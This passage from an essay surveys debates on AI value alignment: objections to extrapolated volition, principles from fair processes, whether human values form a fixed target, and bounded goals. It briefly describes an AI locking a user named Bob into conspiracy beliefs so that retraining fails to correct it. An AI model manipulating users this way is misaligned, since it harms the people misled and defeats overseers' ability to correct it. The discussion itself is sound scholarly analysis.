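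The most serious objection is that reflection may not improve everyone. Althaus and co-authors think that a fanatic who became more like the person he wished to be might be more devout and ruthless, not more open-minded. They imagine a theocratic leader who gains control of a superintelligent AI after a lifetime of torturing opponents. To correct his beliefs, the AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. He has never shown any wish to hear that, so it isn't clear that he would want to hear it "on reflection" either.

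Althaus and co-authors cite research in which around 20% of people in Western societies said that their beliefs need not depend on evidence. If designers aim for "what people would want if they knew more" and assume that knowledge should change people's minds, they have already chosen one kind of ideal person over others. Carroll and colleagues make the same criticism when they class CEV with the goals that favour one "correct" version of a person. I think the choice is defensible, because any choice would reject some people's ideals, but it is still the designers' choice and not just a discovery about what humanity wants.

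### Principles from a fair process

People who can't agree on values might still agree on a fair way to decide. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the main task is to find fair principles for AI that people can endorse on reflection despite their moral disagreements, rather than to find the true moral principles.

In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Keeling criticise the common formula that an AI should be helpful, honest and harmless, because it gives too little guidance when several parties are involved. For example, a manager might ask a chatbot to draft a warning to an employee who is often late because she is ill. The warning may help the manager but harm the employee, and the formula gives no way to weigh the two. Gabriel and Keeling also think that the usual justification for such formulas is of the wrong kind, and that AI should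 follow principles that come out of fair processes, which can differ from one setting to another.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, finds this more plausible than a single correct set of values, but objects that it only moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. The choice of process can matter a lot. In the example of the three residents, the order of the votes decided what the town would build.

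The objection is strong but not decisive. The residents could draw lots for the order, which would give each project a one-in-three chance of going first. Two of them would still prefer something else, but all three might accept the result because nobody had rigged it. People accept elections and court rulings they dislike for much the same reason.

Deciding who takes part is harder. A process open only to free men would have approved slavery, and farmed animals can't take part in any process, so somebody would have to speak for them. Fanatics may reject a compromise even if the others reached it fairly. A fair process therefore needs at least a few substantive commitments in advance, such as a ban on slavery that no vote can overturn.

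Agreed principles also need interpreting. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, draws on findings that the principles conflict or favour neither answer in a substantial share of the comparisons used to train models. The model then has to develop some way of deciding, which shows in the answers it writes for real users. A company could miss this if it only checks how the model handles a fixed collection of answers.

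### Whether there is a fixed target at all

Großmann goes further, arguing that human values do not define a single, unchanging target for a machine. People disagree about what the target should be. Even after they choose one, a machine has incomplete evidence of what they want. Values also change over time, and AI may cause some of the change, as in Bob's case.

One of his examples shows how quickly an agreed goal leads to disputes. Researchers who tried to remove gender bias from a language system broke the link between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". Most people would probably accept this, because queens are female by definition and receptionists aren't. But the goal of removing bias didn't specify where to draw the line, so the researchers had to decide, and other cases are much less clear.

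He also warns against judging a machine's goals by what happens later. Suppose an AI in 2000 had invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The AI's makers would have been delighted. If transformers later cause great harm, someone could say that the AI was misaligned all along, although nobody could have known it at the time. He prefers to set the standard in advance, as courts do when they ask whether a person was careless.

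If the goals people endorse change over time, the obvious answer is to keep an AI's goals open to revision. Großmann favours treating alignment as a continuing process in which people watch how AI affects society and adjust the AI accordingly. This would have let people change a machine built in 1700 to support slavery, once enough of them had turned against slavery.

The main objection is that the machine can influence the revisions. Carroll and colleagues note that retraining a system regularly may not help if it has already locked people in. Once Bob believes the conspiracies, he will ask for more of them at every review. People can also revise their goals for the worse without a machine's influence. Less than 25 years passed between the founding of the Nazi party and the Holocaust. A society might therefore want some parts of a machine's goal, such as its protections for minorities, to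 be much harder to change than others.

Developers may still be able to build useful machines without a complete theory of value. Großmann discusses a reply by Dai and Xiao, who think that developers can manage conflicting goals together without resolving the conflicts. He agrees that inconsistency doesn't stop people from building useful systems, but adds that somebody has to keep making moral choices about them. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people help friends whose wishes change, usually in ways the friends find acceptable, without a theory of which wishes count.

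A machine could also aim for something less than the best. Heylighen recalls the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's argument that reaching a goal usually means keeping many things within acceptable limits, not pushing one number as high as possible. A good nurse keeps a patient's pain, weight and temperature within safe ranges rather than maximising any of them. People often agree about such limits even when they disagree about the ideal. Anna, Ben and Chloe can't settle on a project, but all three would object if the machine spent the grant on a villa for the mayor, so it can rule that out without determining which project is best.
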